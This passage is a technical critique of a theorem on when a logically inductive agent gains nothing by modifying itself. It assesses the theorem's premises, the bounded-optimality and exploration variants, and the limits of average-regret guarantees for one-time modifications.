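6. *Minimal Condition for Rationality*: the agent's probabilities match how often things happen, and its rewards for each pair average out to the pair's true value. Both must hold on any infinite selection of relevant days that a program can make within the agent's time limit.

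Let Vₜ(m) be the agent's estimate on day t for a self-modifying action m, and Vₜ(a) its estimate for an action a that leaves it unchanged. The theorem claims that if the first five premises hold, the average over days of

max(0, Vₜ(m) − maxₐ Vₜ(a))

tends to zero if and only if the sixth holds.

The agent's beliefs come from Eisenstat's Bayesian logical induction, with the extra coherence conditions that Demski and colleagues suggested. Since that construction is incomplete, even a correct proof would apply to an agent that no one yet knows how to build.

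### How much do the premises assume?

Action-Coordination Honesty assumes most of the conclusion. If the action with the highest true value never modifies the agent, then no self-modifying action is truly better than the best ordinary one. The proof then only has to show that the agent's estimates approach the true values. Theorem 3 of *Understanding Trust* instead derives the agent's preference from what the agent knows about its decision rule.

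Requiring a dominant action excludes the button problem, because whether the other choice is green or red, matching it is better. The requirement therefore removes the kind of coordination problem that made a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 difficult.

Independence between branches also excludes cases like the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of oneself, and updateless agents attract interest partly because of how they handle such cases. In an example from the write-up, the first of two actions is worth 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the agent's other response, and the second is worth 0.8 or 0.1. The first action is better by 0.1 either way. But if taking the first action makes the bad response certain and taking the second makes the good one certain, the first is worth 0.2 and the second 0.8. These are the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is always better by a fixed amount but both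 copies do better if they cooperate.

The premise about rewards is also strong, because it requires each pair to have a stable value no matter when or why the agent chooses it. This fails in Garrabrant's bonus problem, where the reward for taking the $10 depends on whether the agent's market expected it to take the $5. Even where the premise holds, it concerns only the rewards the agent receives, but the proof also uses it to guarantee that the agent's estimates approach the true values. That step is plausible for pairs the agent chooses regularly, since the agent could average its past rewards, but the proof still has to show that the agent does something like this.

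The premise guarantees nothing about pairs that the agent chooses only finitely often, because they produce no infinite series of rewards to average. An agent that is not required to explore may never try the pair that has the same effect as a given modification, so its estimate for the modification can stay wrong. Even if it tries that pair, it learns about the modification only if it already believes that the two are worth the same.

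The same difficulty affects the errors in the other steps. The lemma used to show that they vanish requires the supposed action to have positive probability in the limit. But the write-up assumes a deterministic policy, so every action the agent rejects has a limiting probability of zero. The proof defines the error as the maximum over all ordinary actions, including the rejected ones, which the lemma does not cover.

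### Is the condition necessary?

The claim that tiling requires the sixth premise doesn't follow either. Suppose the agent chooses one pair only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and its rewards on those days don't average out to the pair's true value. This violates the premise, because there are infinitely many such days. But there are only 20 of them in the first million, so they have almost no effect on an average over all days. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the agent chooses the pair on a fixed fraction of days.

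The argument about probabilities has a different flaw. The write-up shows that if the agent's probabilities don't match how often things happen, a trader can exploit the market, so the market isn't a logical inductor. At most, this proves that every logical inductor satisfies the condition. To prove that tiling requires the condition, the write-up would have to show that an agent with inaccurate probabilities would prefer to modify itself. But an agent could have very inaccurate probabilities and still not want to modify itself, for example if it wrongly believed that all modifications were worthless.

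### Accepting a limited optimum

*Tiling Without Omniscience* offers two ways to drop the assumption that branches are independent. The first, called bounded optimality, requires the action the agent actually takes to be the best ordinary action whatever its other response is. A pair of observations is *admissible* if it satisfies both this requirement and Action-Coordination Honesty, and the theorem covers only admissible pairs.

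This is weaker than the original premises. In one of the write-up's examples, the first action is worth 0.9 or 0.8, depending on the other response, and the second is worth 0.7 or 0.6. The branches are not independent, because the better response has a probability of 30% if the agent takes the first action and 60% if it takes the second. But the first action averages 0.83 and the second 0.66. The agent takes the first, which is also better for either response, so the pair is admissible.

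However, the theorem doesn't cover cases where the agent has to coordinate its choice with its other response. In the example that resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent takes the second action and gets 0.8, although the first action is better for either response, so the pair is not admissible. The button problem is not admissible either. According to the write-up, the best possible policy may lie outside the admissible cases, in which case the agent has a tiling guarantee only for a worse policy. This version also keeps Action-Coordination Honesty, so it still assumes most of its conclusion.

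### An obligation to explore

The second way replaces the assumptions about dominant actions, independence and honesty with a commitment to explore. The agent must try every pair of ordinary responses infinitely often, but on a shrinking fraction of days. For example, it could explore on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, cycling through the pairs. In the first million days, it would explore 1,000 times, or on 0.1% of days.

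The proof becomes much simpler. The agent learns which pair is best by trying them all, and its average regret tends to zero. Fine-Grained Fairness implies that every self-modifying action is worth the same as some pair the agent can try, so none is worth more than the best pair. The true advantage of modifying on any day is therefore at most that day's regret. In the button problem, the agent finds that the pair "green and green" is worth 1. "Press green and force green" is also worth 1, so the agent gains nothing by modifying itself.

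This is the most promising part of the write-up. The agent can find out what a modification would achieve without making it, by temporarily giving the response the modification would force. This version also covers coordination problems between two responses, which the other versions exclude. But the agent is no longer trusting a later choice that it cannot predict, because it has tried every pair of responses and knows the best one. The result is therefore closer to the theorem for UDT 1.1, in which the agent chooses everything at once. Like Theorem 3, the method works only for modifications whose effects the agent can list.

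Exploring has other drawbacks. If one of four pairs sends every van to the wrong city, the warehouse program uses that pair 250 times in the first million days and never stops entirely. The write-up notes that an agent that decides only once can't use this method. The proof also requires the rewards for each pair to vary around a fixed average. In the version of Troll Bridge where the troll attacks only exploring agents, crossing has one value on exploration days and another on all other days, so this requirement isn't met.

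Like other exploring agents, this one would prefer a successor that doesn't explore, so *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* could not allow exploration. *Tiling Without Omniscience* avoids this conflict for two reasons. Exploration days become too rare to affect the average, and the agent's self-modifying actions can change a single response but cannot cancel the exploration schedule.

### One permanent change

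An average that tends to zero gives little assurance about a modification that the agent can make only once. If the agent overvalued rewiring on day 1, it would rewire itself then, and the rest of the average would cover days when the original agent no longer existed. To rule this out, the theorem would need to bound the agent's preference for rewiring on each day when it could rewire itself.

*Tiling Without Omniscience* also argues that the agent can recognise its own stability, because every quantity in the proof is one of its own prices. The agent chooses an action by comparing these prices directly, and doesn't need further beliefs about whether they are reliable. This argument assumes that the successor uses the same market. The paper leaves open what happens if the successor has its own market, and suggests that the agent could specify which statements the successor's beliefs must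 handle correctly, without predicting what the successor will do.
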